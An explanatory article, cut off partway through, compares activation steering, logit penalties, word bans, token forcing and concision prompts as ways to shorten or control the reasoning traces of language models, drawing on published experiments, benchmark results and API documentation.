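# Activation steering compared with token forcing, word bans and prompts for controlling how a model reasons

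## Where each method acts when a model writes its next token

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made these models well known. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an open reasoning model, a special start-of-thinking token opens the thinking block, a special end-of-thinking token closes it, and the answer follows. The text inside the block is the reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, the trace for one response can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. OpenAI bills all of these tokens as output, although the user never sees them.

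Part of that length comes from reflection steps, the passages in which a model checks, doubts or revises earlier work. They often begin with "Wait". Some catch a mistake, but many go over a result the model already has. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) measures this by finding, for each question, the earliest step at which a trial answer matches the model's final answer. Across five models and five benchmarks, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. This share probably overestimates how many tokens could be saved, since the step can only be identified in hindsight. If a model reaches an answer, abandons it and later returns to it, the measure also counts all the reasoning in between as waste.

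Longer reasoning can also hurt accuracy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that models write very long chains for easy problems and too little for hard ones. The people who run these models therefore want shorter traces to save money and waiting time, and sometimes to get better answers. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, divide the remedies into those that train the model further and those that need no training. Prompts, inserted tokens, word bans and the usual kind of steering vector are in the second group, since they leave the weights unchanged and are applied while the model runs. What each can do depends largely on where in the computation it acts.

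### One generation step

A model writes one token at a time. At each step its input is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + layer_ℓ(h(ℓ−1))

Inside a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Each layer stores two vectors for every past token, a key and a value, in the attention cache, or KV cache. Attention uses these vectors when the model processes later tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

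After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the output matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then samples a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

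A concision prompt ("reason briefly, do not re-check") acts at the start of this cycle by adding words to the input, and its effect depends on how the model processes them. A steering vector acts in the middle, changing the hidden states directly. A logit penalty lowers the scores of chosen tokens just before sampling. Token forcing acts at the end, when the program replaces the sampled token with another, such as "Wait" to prolong the thinking or the end-of-thinking token to stop it.

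### A three-token example

Suppose the model's vocabulary had only three tokens. At the start of a new sentence in the reasoning trace, it gave "Wait" a logit of 2.0, "So" 1.0 and "The" 0.5.

| | "Wait" | "So" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Penalty of 2 on "Wait" | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Ban on "Wait" | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| "Wait" forced | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty lowers the logit of "Wait" from 2 to 0, and the softmax redistributes the probability. A ban subtracts a number so large that "Wait" practically never appears. In each of the first three rows, "So" remains about 1.65 times as likely as "The", because neither the penalty nor the ban changes their logits. Both methods make "Wait" less likely without adding information about which other token would be the better continuation.

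A penalty's effect depends on the position. If the model had just made an obvious slip, "Wait" might have a logit of 8, and with the other two unchanged its probability would be 0.999. A penalty of 2 lowers that to 0.989. A moderate penalty therefore mostly removes "Wait" where other tokens were about as likely and leaves it where the model strongly favored it, while a ban removes it in both cases. The moderate penalty would be the better tool if a model's confidence in writing "Wait" tracked its need to check, but that would have to be tested.

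### The steering vector

Steering adds a fixed direction v to the hidden state at some layer, usually for every token the model generates:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and its sign sets the direction of the effect. Researchers usually compute v by averaging the hidden states from each of two kinds of passage, such as reflection steps and ordinary steps, and subtracting one average from the other. If v points towards reflection, a negative α should make the model check its work less.

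*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a typical procedure, although it studies a different behaviour. The experimenters took the mean difference at layer 40, scaled it to unit length, and added it at every token position. They chose a middle layer so that the remaining half of the network could act on the change. They used half of their 100 items to build the vector and the other half to test it. The method needs little data. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) call 128 training examples per group standard in *What Drives Representation Steering?*

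The simplest place to add the vector is after the last layer, and there steering turns out to be nothing new. Leave the final normalisation aside for a moment. The logits are then Wh, and adding αv gives

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The second term doesn't depend on h, so it is the same list of numbers at every position in every trace, with one number per token in the vocabulary. Steering after the last layer therefore amounts to a fixed logit bias. In the three-token example, let Wv be −1 for "Wait", 0 for "So" and 0.5 for "The". With α = 2, the logits become 0, 1 and 1.5, and the probabilities become 0.12, 0.33 and 0.55. Setting logit biases of −2, 0 and +1 would give the same probabilities.

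The normalisation complicates this only slightly. Most current models divide the hidden state by its root-mean-square size before applying W. If that size is r before steering and r′ after, the old logits are multiplied by r/r′, which works like a small change in sampling temperature. The bias is divided by r′, so it keeps its direction while its size varies a little between positions.

Not every list of logit biases has an equivalent steering vector. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens but hidden states of only 2,304 numbers. Vectors of that length can produce only a small fraction of the possible bias lists, so a vector that lowers the logit for "Wait" will generally change the logits of thousands of other tokens too. A logit penalty can lower "Wait" alone, which makes it more precise than steering for suppressing a few unwanted words.

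*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) shows that a steering vector can work largely by inserting a word. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train vectors, one layer at a time, to raise a model's scores on mathematics questions. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector alone closed over half the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. Multiplied by the output matrix, this vector pointed most strongly to the word "To", and nearly all its effect fell on the first token of the response. When the researchers removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B the corresponding word was "Step". With greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest token), adding that word worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector also disturbed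 every later token. These vectors improved reasoning and did not shorten the model's traces, but edits to hidden states made for other purposes can work the same way.

### Why an earlier layer can do more

When the edit happens at an earlier layer, every later layer processes h + αv nonlinearly, so the same vector can make "Wait" more likely in one context, less likely in another and have no effect in a third. Sinii and colleagues found that Qwen's next-to-last-layer vector raised accuracy more than its last-layer vector did, and that it worked mainly through the MLP. It promoted "To" at the start and also made words for work in progress more likely, such as "calculations" where the model would otherwise have written "solution".

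Steering also changes the attention cache, whereas prompts, forced tokens and penalties influence later steps only through text. Suppose a penalty on "Wait" leads the model to write "So". The hidden states for "So" are the same ones the untouched model would have computed if it had sampled that word on its own. If a steering vector is added at a middle layer instead, the keys and values cached for "So" change in every layer above, and all later tokens attend to them. Steering can therefore change the course of a trace without changing the next word. It can also put the model into states that no text would produce, which is one reason strong steering often ends in gibberish.

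Because v is added at every token, and each new token also reads a cache that carries the earlier additions, the effect can build up. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) identifies this build-up as the reason ordinary steering is unstable and sensitive to settings, and proposes editing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt. This explanation favors the paper's own method, but the mechanism it describes follows directly from the formula.

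An early edit may still have no useful effect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested mean-difference vectors on questions with one-token answers and found that success depended heavily on whether the concept already lined up with the output matrix at that layer. Across 24 concept families and five models, the rank correlation between this alignment and the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector meant to change "London" answers to "Paris" worked at a late layer but had no effect at the middle layer, the usual default. Steering at the middle layer did affect refusal in a small Llama model. These results count against the assumption that intervening deeper inside a model gives more control, though one-token answers are a narrow test of a method that is most promising for long reasoning traces.

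There is also evidence that steering vectors act partly like a fixed bias, wherever they are added. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compared trained vectors with the rows of the output matrix and found that the layer 17 vector pointed towards words for checking and validating, and the layer 30 vector towards "because", "therefore" and "however". These are much like the words someone would list for a logit penalty. Sinii and colleagues measured how the shift caused by an early vector varied from token to token as it passed through later layers. The shift drifted, but it kept a common direction throughout and became more uniform again at the final layer. Some of an early vector's effect is therefore the same at every token, and a bias list could in principle copy that part, so the case for steering rests on the part that depends on context.

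### Access and cost

| Method | Access | Set-up | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concision prompt | Text only | Try a few wordings | A few dozen input tokens |
| Token forcing | Text only, but including the model's unfinished output | Choose a phrase or a stopping rule | Almost none |
| Logit penalty or word ban | Logits, or a host's bias setting | List the tokens, with their spellings and capitalised forms | A few subtractions per token |
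| Steering vector | Weights and hidden states | Label passages, compute averages, search for layer and strength | One vector addition per token |

Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, finds that steering saves too little computation at run time for this to be a strong argument in its favor, though people sometimes use it as one. Wu estimates that a steering prompt of 400 tokens adds well under 1% to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens. A vector adds even less, but it takes effort to build and to fit into the software that serves the model, and Wu recommends starting with a prompt as the baseline. In AxBench, a benchmark for making a model bring up a given concept, steering methods lagged behind simple prompts.

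For the strongest models, the comparison is mostly hypothetical because customers cannot access the parts of the model they would need. In late 2026, the main control available is an effort setting, which Anthropic describes as controlling how many tokens its Claude models spend on a response. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", but the accepted settings vary by model; GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject "none". The raw trace stays hidden, so customers cannot insert a "Wait" into it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that thinking is always on in both models, and that requests return an error if they try to disable it, set a fixed thinking budget or write the beginning of the model's reply. Google Cloud documents a thinking level for Gemini 3 models in place of the token budget used by the older Gemini 2.5, and does not let users turn thinking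 off in Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro.

Prompts can become less effective from one model to the next. In Anthropic's tests, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking, but it did not stop its successor, Fable 5.2, at medium effort or above. Anthropic tells developers to delete such lines and lower the effort level instead.

Both companies let developers cap the total number of tokens. This cap cuts the output off, whereas budget forcing writes the end-of-thinking token at the limit so that the model goes on to give an answer. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the customer can pay for a response with no visible text. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first to avoid this.

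The standard interface for logit penalties, described in AI SDK's *OpenAI Provider* documentation, is a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to a token's logit, with −100 acting as a ban. Reasoning models have often not supported it. In 2025 Microsoft listed it among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support on its cloud, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference still warns that parameter support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models.

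Companies that host open-weight models allow more. Weights & Biases accepts logit biases in its request format, although some of the models it hosts may ignore them. Tinfoil returns the reasoning trace in a separate field. It says that Kimi K3.1 Pro always reasons, but the *Reasoning effort* page of another host, Doubleword, lists "none" as a supported setting for that model. Steering generally requires running the weights oneself, so the experiments use open models. According to Zhu and Li, the most common are Alibaba's QwQ and the small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to imitate its traces. Both date from early 2025, and results from them may not carry over to current models.

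### What a fair comparison needs

Most papers report accuracy and the number of tokens. Each method has a setting (strength, penalty size, token budget or wording) that trades one for the other. If a steering vector cuts tokens by 30% and accuracy by one point, while a prompt cuts tokens by 10% without reducing accuracy, those results don't show which method is better. A fair test runs every method at several settings on the same questions and compares accuracy at equal token counts.

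Combining accuracy and length into a single score does not solve the problem. Zhu and Li list a score that divides the square of accuracy by the average length. If a model gets 80% right with 10,000 tokens and a modified version gets 60% right with 5,000, the modified version scores higher, though few users would prefer it.

Plain truncation makes a useful yardstick here. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts a finished trace at the end of each step k, has the model answer several times from there, and records the share of correct answers, P(k). The reference point is the shortest prefix that reaches the highest accuracy:

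k* = min { k : P(k) = max P(j) over all j }

No method can stop at k* in practice, because finding it requires the whole trace and the right answer. But the curve P(k) shows what cutting the trace short alone achieves at each length, and a method that edits hidden states should at least beat that.

A fair comparison also requires tuning prompts, word bans and token forcing as much as steering. Steering papers commonly search over layers and strengths. If they then compare the best result with one untested prompt, or with a ban on the single word "Wait", steering's lead may come from the search. The tuning questions have to be separate from the test questions, and small test sets need repeated sampling. AIME, a mathematics competition popular in this research, has 30 questions a year, so one lucky answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Sinii and colleagues therefore averaged 32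 attempts per question on it.

For steering, the test needs a random vector of the same length as v, added at the same layer. Any large disturbance may shorten a trace, for instance by disrupting the reasoning, and layers differ widely in how strongly they amplify a random vector. Only the part of v's effect that exceeds the random vector's effect comes from the meaning of v's direction. A run at zero strength is also worthwhile and takes little compute. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used one to check whether the steering software itself changed the outputs.

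A token limit that is too low can make a steered model look more accurate than the unmodified one when it is actually less accurate. For example, if the unmodified model would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but needs more than 8,000 tokens for 12 of those 80, it scores 68 under an 8,000-token limit. A steered version that always finishes within the limit and answers 74 correctly then appears to gain six points, although it would score six points lower than the unmodified model if both had enough tokens. The limit has to be high enough for almost every unmodified trace to reach its answer, and a paper that reports both a large token saving and a rise in accuracy should state how many unmodified traces hit the limit.

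## Ending, prolonging or skipping the thinking by inserting tokens

Much of the work on token forcing starts from budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*. They were looking for the simplest way to reproduce OpenAI's results with o1, a model that answers better when it thinks for longer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba, on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a reasoning trace from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The resulting model, s1-32B, writes a thinking block before it answers, and budget forcing controls the length of that block by inserting tokens.

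### The procedure and its gain on AIME

If the thinking reaches an upper limit, the program that runs the model writes the end-of-thinking token itself, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. If the model is about to stop thinking earlier than the experimenter wants, the program blocks the end-of-thinking token and writes "Wait" instead. The model continues as though it had written the word itself, and the program can repeat this each time the model is about to stop. In one example, s1-32B counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

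Without inserted tokens, s1-32B solved 15 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions (50%), using about 6,100 thinking tokens on average. With "Wait" inserted repeatedly, it solved 17 (57%) and used about 7,300. Accuracy had levelled off by the sixth insertion, and blocking the end of thinking too often could send the model into repetitive loops. On AIME 2025, the number of correct answers rose from 8 with no insertions to 11 with four.

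The other two benchmarks were MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On both, the model scored slightly lower with four insertions than with two. The headline scores (56.7% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH500 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond) seem to reflect the best setting for each benchmark, because no single number of insertions in the detailed results gives all three.

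Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether the word matters. They blocked the end of thinking twice and inserted different strings, or nothing at all:

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| End blocked, nothing inserted | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

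"Wait" beat "Hmm" by one AIME question and tied with it everywhere else, which is far too little to show that "Wait" is special. Scores in this experiment could change noticeably between runs even with greedy decoding and a fixed random seed, because small numerical differences grow over thousands of tokens. For another pair of models that were one AIME question apart, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points. The table shows more clearly that inserting nothing hurt performance, losing 14 questions on MATH500. A model that has just finished its work probably needs some cue about what to do next, and several words can provide it.

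A week after the first release, the group regenerated the training traces with DeepSeek-R1 and trained a better model, s1.1. It solved 56.7% of AIME 2024 and 50.0% of AIME 2025, and adding "Wait" once or twice changed neither score. The MATH500 score rose by one point and the GPQA Diamond score by three points (six questions). The AIME gain that made the method famous therefore did not appear in the first stronger model its inventors tried.

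### Forcing against length instructions

The same paper was early in comparing token forcing with prompts. It measures control as the share of test runs in which the average thinking length stayed within the requested limit. Budget forcing scores 100% because it enforces the limit, while prompts score much lower.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained a separate version of the model to follow token limits, using traces labelled with instructions such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens". This model wrote 7,939 tokens on average when asked for at most 1,024, and 7,500 when allowed 16,384. It met the limit in two runs out of five, both with limits above what it would have written anyway.

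Another experiment set the limit in steps, with a countdown in the trace. When asked for 16 steps, the model produced 123, and when asked for 256, it produced 136. Sometimes it counted past zero into negative numbers. Once the program enforced the 16-step limit, the average step grew from 60 tokens to 96, which made up for part of the cut.

Vaguer instructions to s1-32B itself also had odd effects. On AIME 2024, the model averaged 6,109 thinking tokens and 50% accuracy with no request about length. Asking for a short amount of thinking raised the average to 8,033 tokens and lowered accuracy to 30%, while asking for long thinking and extra checks resulted in 9,651 tokens and 36.7% accuracy. On MATH500, the request for short thinking reduced token use by 23% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

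In the paper's summary, budget forcing reaches a best AIME score of 56.7%, and the instructions reach between 36.7% and 40%. These scores are not directly comparable, because the models with token and step limits were trained differently from s1-32B, were weaker before any forcing, and never received the extra "Wait"s. A better comparison holds the model fixed. With a 2,048-token instruction, the model solved 30% of the questions whether it ran on to 7,158 tokens or the program cut it off at 2,048. With a 4,096-token instruction, it solved 33.3% either way and used about half as many tokens when forced. Truncation severely reduced accuracy only at 1,024 tokens, from 26.7% to 3.3%. In this model, at least, truncation produced the shorter trace that the instruction had asked for, without measurably reducing accuracy at the two higher limits.

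Muennighoff and colleagues also sampled each question repeatedly until a trace came in under a length limit, which took 655 attempts on average for a limit of 3,500 tokens. With this method, accuracy tended to fall as the limit rose, the opposite of what happened with forcing. Based on inspecting one question, they suggest that short traces tend to be the ones where the model picked the right approach from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Cutting a long trace short doesn't give the model that good start, so the result doesn't show that shorter traces are better in themselves. The same caution applies to any method, including steering, whose designers cite the finding that a model's correct traces are shorter than its wrong ones.

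### What remains after truncation is taken out

The graph that drew attention to s1 shows accuracy rising as the thinking budget grows. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Guojun Wu separately tested the method's three components on AIME 2024: fine-tuning on long traces, the upper limit on thinking, and the added "Wait"s.

The upper limit explains most of the curve. When Wu varied the limit, accuracy rose with it in all four models, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no fine-tuning on long reasoning traces and solves few AIME questions at any length. Accuracy rises because questions need solutions of different lengths, and a tighter limit cuts off more of those solutions. The left part of the graph therefore shows accuracy lost to truncation, and the top shows the model's accuracy without intervention. In o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, reinforcement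 learning produced longer reasoning, which took the models past their earlier peak.

The chat models began to get fewer questions right once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed, but s1 still answered some questions correctly with only a third of its original output. The s1 result fits the finding in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that models often reach their final answer well before the trace ends.

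Adding "Wait" was much less dependable. Wu followed s1 through seven insertions. Accuracy looked steady until the fourth, when it rose, and then fell at the fifth. The total was the same after one "Wait" as after two, but with the second the model failed a problem it had just solved and solved one it had just failed. Wu illustrates the pattern with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model first answers 9.11, switches to 9.8 after one "Wait", and returns to 9.11 after the next. Without the right answer to check against, a program cannot determine when to stop adding "Wait".

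In a second test with three runs per model, Wu measured how often the responses changed. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the only reasoning model in the test by this article's definition, stayed at 77.8% through two insertions of "Wait". The model kept its answer in about 98% of cases, and more than half of its responses to the second "Wait" were word-for-word copies of its response to the first. Two Qwen chat models and DeepSeek-V3 gained between 1.7 and 3.3 points in accuracy. Much higher sampling temperatures made the responses less repetitive, but accuracy fell sharply in most of the models.

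These extra models did not get quite the same treatment as s1. Wu reached them through an interface, let them finish a response, added "Wait" and sent the whole conversation back. That is closer to asking a model to review a finished answer than to blocking the end-of-thinking token in the middle of a trace. The limits of the interface probably also explain why the distilled 32B model kept reasoning when Wu asked it in the system prompt to stop early. Other experimenters have cut the same model off by writing the end-of-thinking token into its output. The evidence against "Wait" in s1 itself is firmer, since it comes from the outputs that the s1 group published.

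A later experiment on a small model supports the same conclusion. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 525 of the s1.1 traces and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They gave it between 1 and 16 thinking steps of 256 tokens, joined by "Wait". Accuracy rose with the number of steps, and faster than in the model without fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model had learned to write very long responses. Three quarters of them hit the token limit when it had one step, and 85% did with 16. It did best when it could write freely up to 32,000 tokens. The added steps therefore probably helped mostly by giving back room that the step limit had taken away.

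Tarunokusumo and Cunha then trained the model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded short correct answers. Under the same step limits, it became 9.2 points more accurate on average and used 41.8% fewer tokens. Inserting "Wait" lengthens the response but, unlike this training, doesn't require changing the model's weights.

### Skipping the thinking block

Token forcing can also remove the thinking altogether. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called NoThinking, in which the program writes a complete thinking block before the model generates anything. The block contains only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then continues after the end-of-thinking token, where it would normally present its solution.

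The name "NoThinking" is a little misleading, because the model still works through the problem in its visible answer. It drops most of the searching, doubting and re-checking. On one AIME problem about logarithms, the ordinary response ran to 6,099 tokens and the NoThinking response to 373. The prompts in that example also differed, since the ordinary one included an instruction to think carefully and reason step by step, and the NoThinking one included an instruction to answer directly without any thinking process. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the forced thinking block and the instruction.

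Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving. With no token limit, NoThinking matched ordinary thinking on the two theorem-proving sets while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five, it was less accurate on a single attempt.

They then compared the two at similar token counts, using budget forcing to limit the thinking. On AMC 2023, an easier competition than AIME, NoThinking solved 51.3% with about 700 tokens, while truncated thinking solved 28.9%. NoThinking generally stayed ahead up to about 3,000 tokens, but at around 3,500 tokens thinking did better on a single attempt. On the programming benchmark, thinking did better even at low budgets, probably because skipping the block saved few tokens on those tasks.

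The experimenters matched the token budgets in a way that favored NoThinking. They ran NoThinking first, then set the limit for thinking slightly below NoThinking's average length. NoThinking could therefore use 1,500 tokens on a hard question and 300 on an easy one, while thinking had to stop at the same point on every question. At 700 tokens, a model that would normally write several thousand has barely begun. A truncated model also had to give its final answer at once, without writing out a solution. The comparison shows that a complete short solution beats the opening of a long one when the budget is small, but it doesn't show that the rest of the long one is useless.

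### Many short attempts instead of one long one

NoThinking looked better still when the model could make several attempts. Ma and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and found that NoThinking caught up with unlimited thinking as k grew. Using several attempts requires a way to pick out the right answer, which a proof checker does reliably in theorem proving. On the benchmark MiniF2F, several NoThinking attempts with a checker solved 36.4% of the problems, against 34.8% for a single attempt with full thinking. The longest NoThinking attempt averaged 1,200 tokens, compared with 7,767 for full thinking, and all the NoThinking attempts together used 3.9 times fewer tokens than the single full-thinking attempt.

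Mathematics questions have no such checker, so the experimenters chose among the sampled answers by a vote that gave more weight to those in which the model was more confident. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, NoThinking then reached 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for one full trace, with one-ninth the latency. Latency here is the length of the longest attempt, which determines how long the user waits if all attempts run at once. The saving in total tokens applies only to theorem proving.

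Much of this gain came from sampling, as the paper's more detailed results make clear. Thinking can vote as well:

| Benchmark | Token limit per attempt | Thinking, with voting | NoThinking, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1,800 | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 4,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 77.5% | 85.0% |
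| OlympiadBench | 3,000 | 58.5% | 55.8% |

On OlympiadBench, truncated thinking with voting beat both NoThinking with voting and the single full trace. NoThinking may have used fewer tokens than its limit allowed, so the rows may not match exactly in token use. Still, NoThinking's advantage is large at tight limits and shrinks or reverses once the limit reaches 3,000 to 4,000 tokens, as it did for single attempts.

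### Why a second study found large losses

A reader who knows only those results may be surprised by Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their own method is a word ban, and they ran NoThinking, which they call NoThink, as a baseline. It lost heavily on AIME 2024:

| Model | Ordinary thinking: accuracy (tokens) | NoThink: accuracy (tokens) |
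|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% (14,142) | 46.7% (7,980) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% (15,161) | 34.7% (6,200) |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% (12,720) | 25.3% (2,511) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.7% (7,755) | 18.7% (3,895) |

Different token budgets explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues gave ordinary thinking up to 32,768 tokens and forced NoThink to answer at 10,000. They compared a short method with a long one, each at or near its natural length, whereas the favorable results for NoThinking come from comparisons at equal token counts. Both studies found that skipping the thinking lowers accuracy on single attempts at AIME when token counts aren't matched. Neither study ran QwQ-32B with its thinking cut off at about 8,000 tokens. Without that result, we can tell little from the gap between 46.7% and 73.3% about whether skipping is better or worse than truncating for this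 model.

The models also behaved differently. QwQ-32B still wrote almost 8,000 tokens on average after a block announcing that it had finished thinking. It evidently moved much of its reasoning into the answer, and many of its answers were probably cut off by the 10,000-token limit. Qwen3-32B, which has a trained non-thinking mode, did stop, at about 2,500 tokens, but its score fell by 56 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tokens around the thinking block influence a model's output without precisely controlling its reasoning. Their prompt may have contributed to QwQ-32B's continued reasoning, since it contained the forced block but no instruction to answer directly.

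Differences in set-up between papers can affect scores more than the interventions do. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Wang and colleagues report 34.7% on AIME 2024 with ordinary thinking. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, report 53.5% for the same model on the same questions, despite allowing it only about half as many tokens. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues ran most models without the chat template, the standard formatting the model saw in training. Accuracy losses from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

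### Forcing one word at the start

Starting the thinking with the word "To" is a much smaller intervention than skipping it, but can shorten a trace by almost as much. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7B model started this way used 5.4 times fewer tokens and kept 60% of its accuracy, while a 32B model used 3.3 times fewer and kept 68%. The paper also tests a steering vector against early cut-off and appended "Wait".

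The first word probably influences what kind of text the model goes on to write. Long reasoning traces tend to open with "Okay" or "Alright", while a textbook solution opens with something like "To determine which number is larger". Forcing "To" starts the model on a textbook solution, and every later token is conditioned on that start. This would also fit the result of Sinii and colleagues, in which the same word raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model did not usually check its own work at length, so steering it towards an orderly solution could help without cutting out useful checks.

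Whether 60% is a good result depends on the questions. When Zhang and colleagues tested NoThinking on a 7B model, the reduction was about 5.3-fold on both MATH500 and AIME 2024, but the model kept 89% of its accuracy on MATH500 and 45% on AIME 2024.

### Which questions can do without thinking

Zhang and colleagues simplified NoThinking further by leaving the thinking block empty, so that the response starts with the end-of-thinking token. For each MATH500 problem, they sampled 16 responses with thinking and 16 without from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and sorted the problems by their five official difficulty levels. The two modes were about equally accurate on levels 1 to 3, with skipping slightly better on level 1. Thinking was clearly more accurate only on the harder levels, and even at level 4 it improved the success rate on fewer than half of the problems.

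The totals for whole benchmarks show how quickly the cost grows:

| Model | Benchmark | Thinking: accuracy (tokens) | Skipping: accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GSM8K | 87.9% (682) | 85.1% (283) |
| 7B | MATH500 | 90.2% (3,674) | 80.6% (697) |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 53.5% (10,306) | 24.2% (1,929) |
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 79.0% (978) | 69.8% (280) |
| 1.5B | MATH500 | 80.6% (4,887) | 67.2% (658) |
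| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 29.4% (12,073) | 14.0% (2,190) |

The measured AIME gaps may understate the real ones, since traces averaging 10,000 to 12,000 tokens suggest that some reached the 16,000-token limit. Which problems are easy also depends on the model. On grade-school problems, skipping the thinking lowered the 7B model's score by three points and the 1.5B model's by nine.

The effect of skipping the thinking also depends on the subject. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 fields, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 51.2% without the thinking block. Ordinary thinking took only 1,257 tokens on average there, and without the block the model wrote just 128. Wang and colleagues found a similar drop with Qwen3-32B on GPQA Diamond, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 50.5% and the response shrank to 605 tokens. The model still reasons without the block on mathematics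 problems because they call for a worked solution, whereas it can answer a multiple-choice question with just a letter. A short ordinary trace is therefore weak evidence that a question needs no thinking.

Zhang and colleagues exploited these differences by using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to skip thinking. During training, half of the sampled responses began with the end-of-thinking token and half with a word such as "Alright". The reward favored skipping as long as accuracy did not drop. The trained 7B model skipped thinking on 99.6% of GSM8K questions, 76.6% of MATH500 and 6.3% of AIME 2024. It used 40% fewer tokens on average and was 2.3 points more accurate.

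Training must have improved the short solutions themselves as well as the choice of when to skip, because on GSM8K the trained model skipped almost every time and scored 91.0%, six points more than the untrained model did when it always skipped. A program that only inserts tokens gets neither benefit, so it needs some outside signal of which questions are easy. Confidence-based early exit tries to get that signal from the model's confidence as it works.

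## Asking for shorter reasoning in the prompt

A prompt that asks for shorter reasoning lets the model decide when to stop thinking, whereas with token insertion an outside program has to decide. The model has processed the question, so it may be able to identify what it can leave out. The prompt also works through any interface, including those that hide the reasoning trace. However, it depends on the model following an instruction about its own reasoning, which the open reasoning models of 2025 did poorly.

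### The instructions in use

The simplest prompt asks the model to be brief or to leave out repeated checks. For example, *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) compares an edit to the model's internals with a baseline prompt that asks for concise reasoning without unnecessary re-checks.

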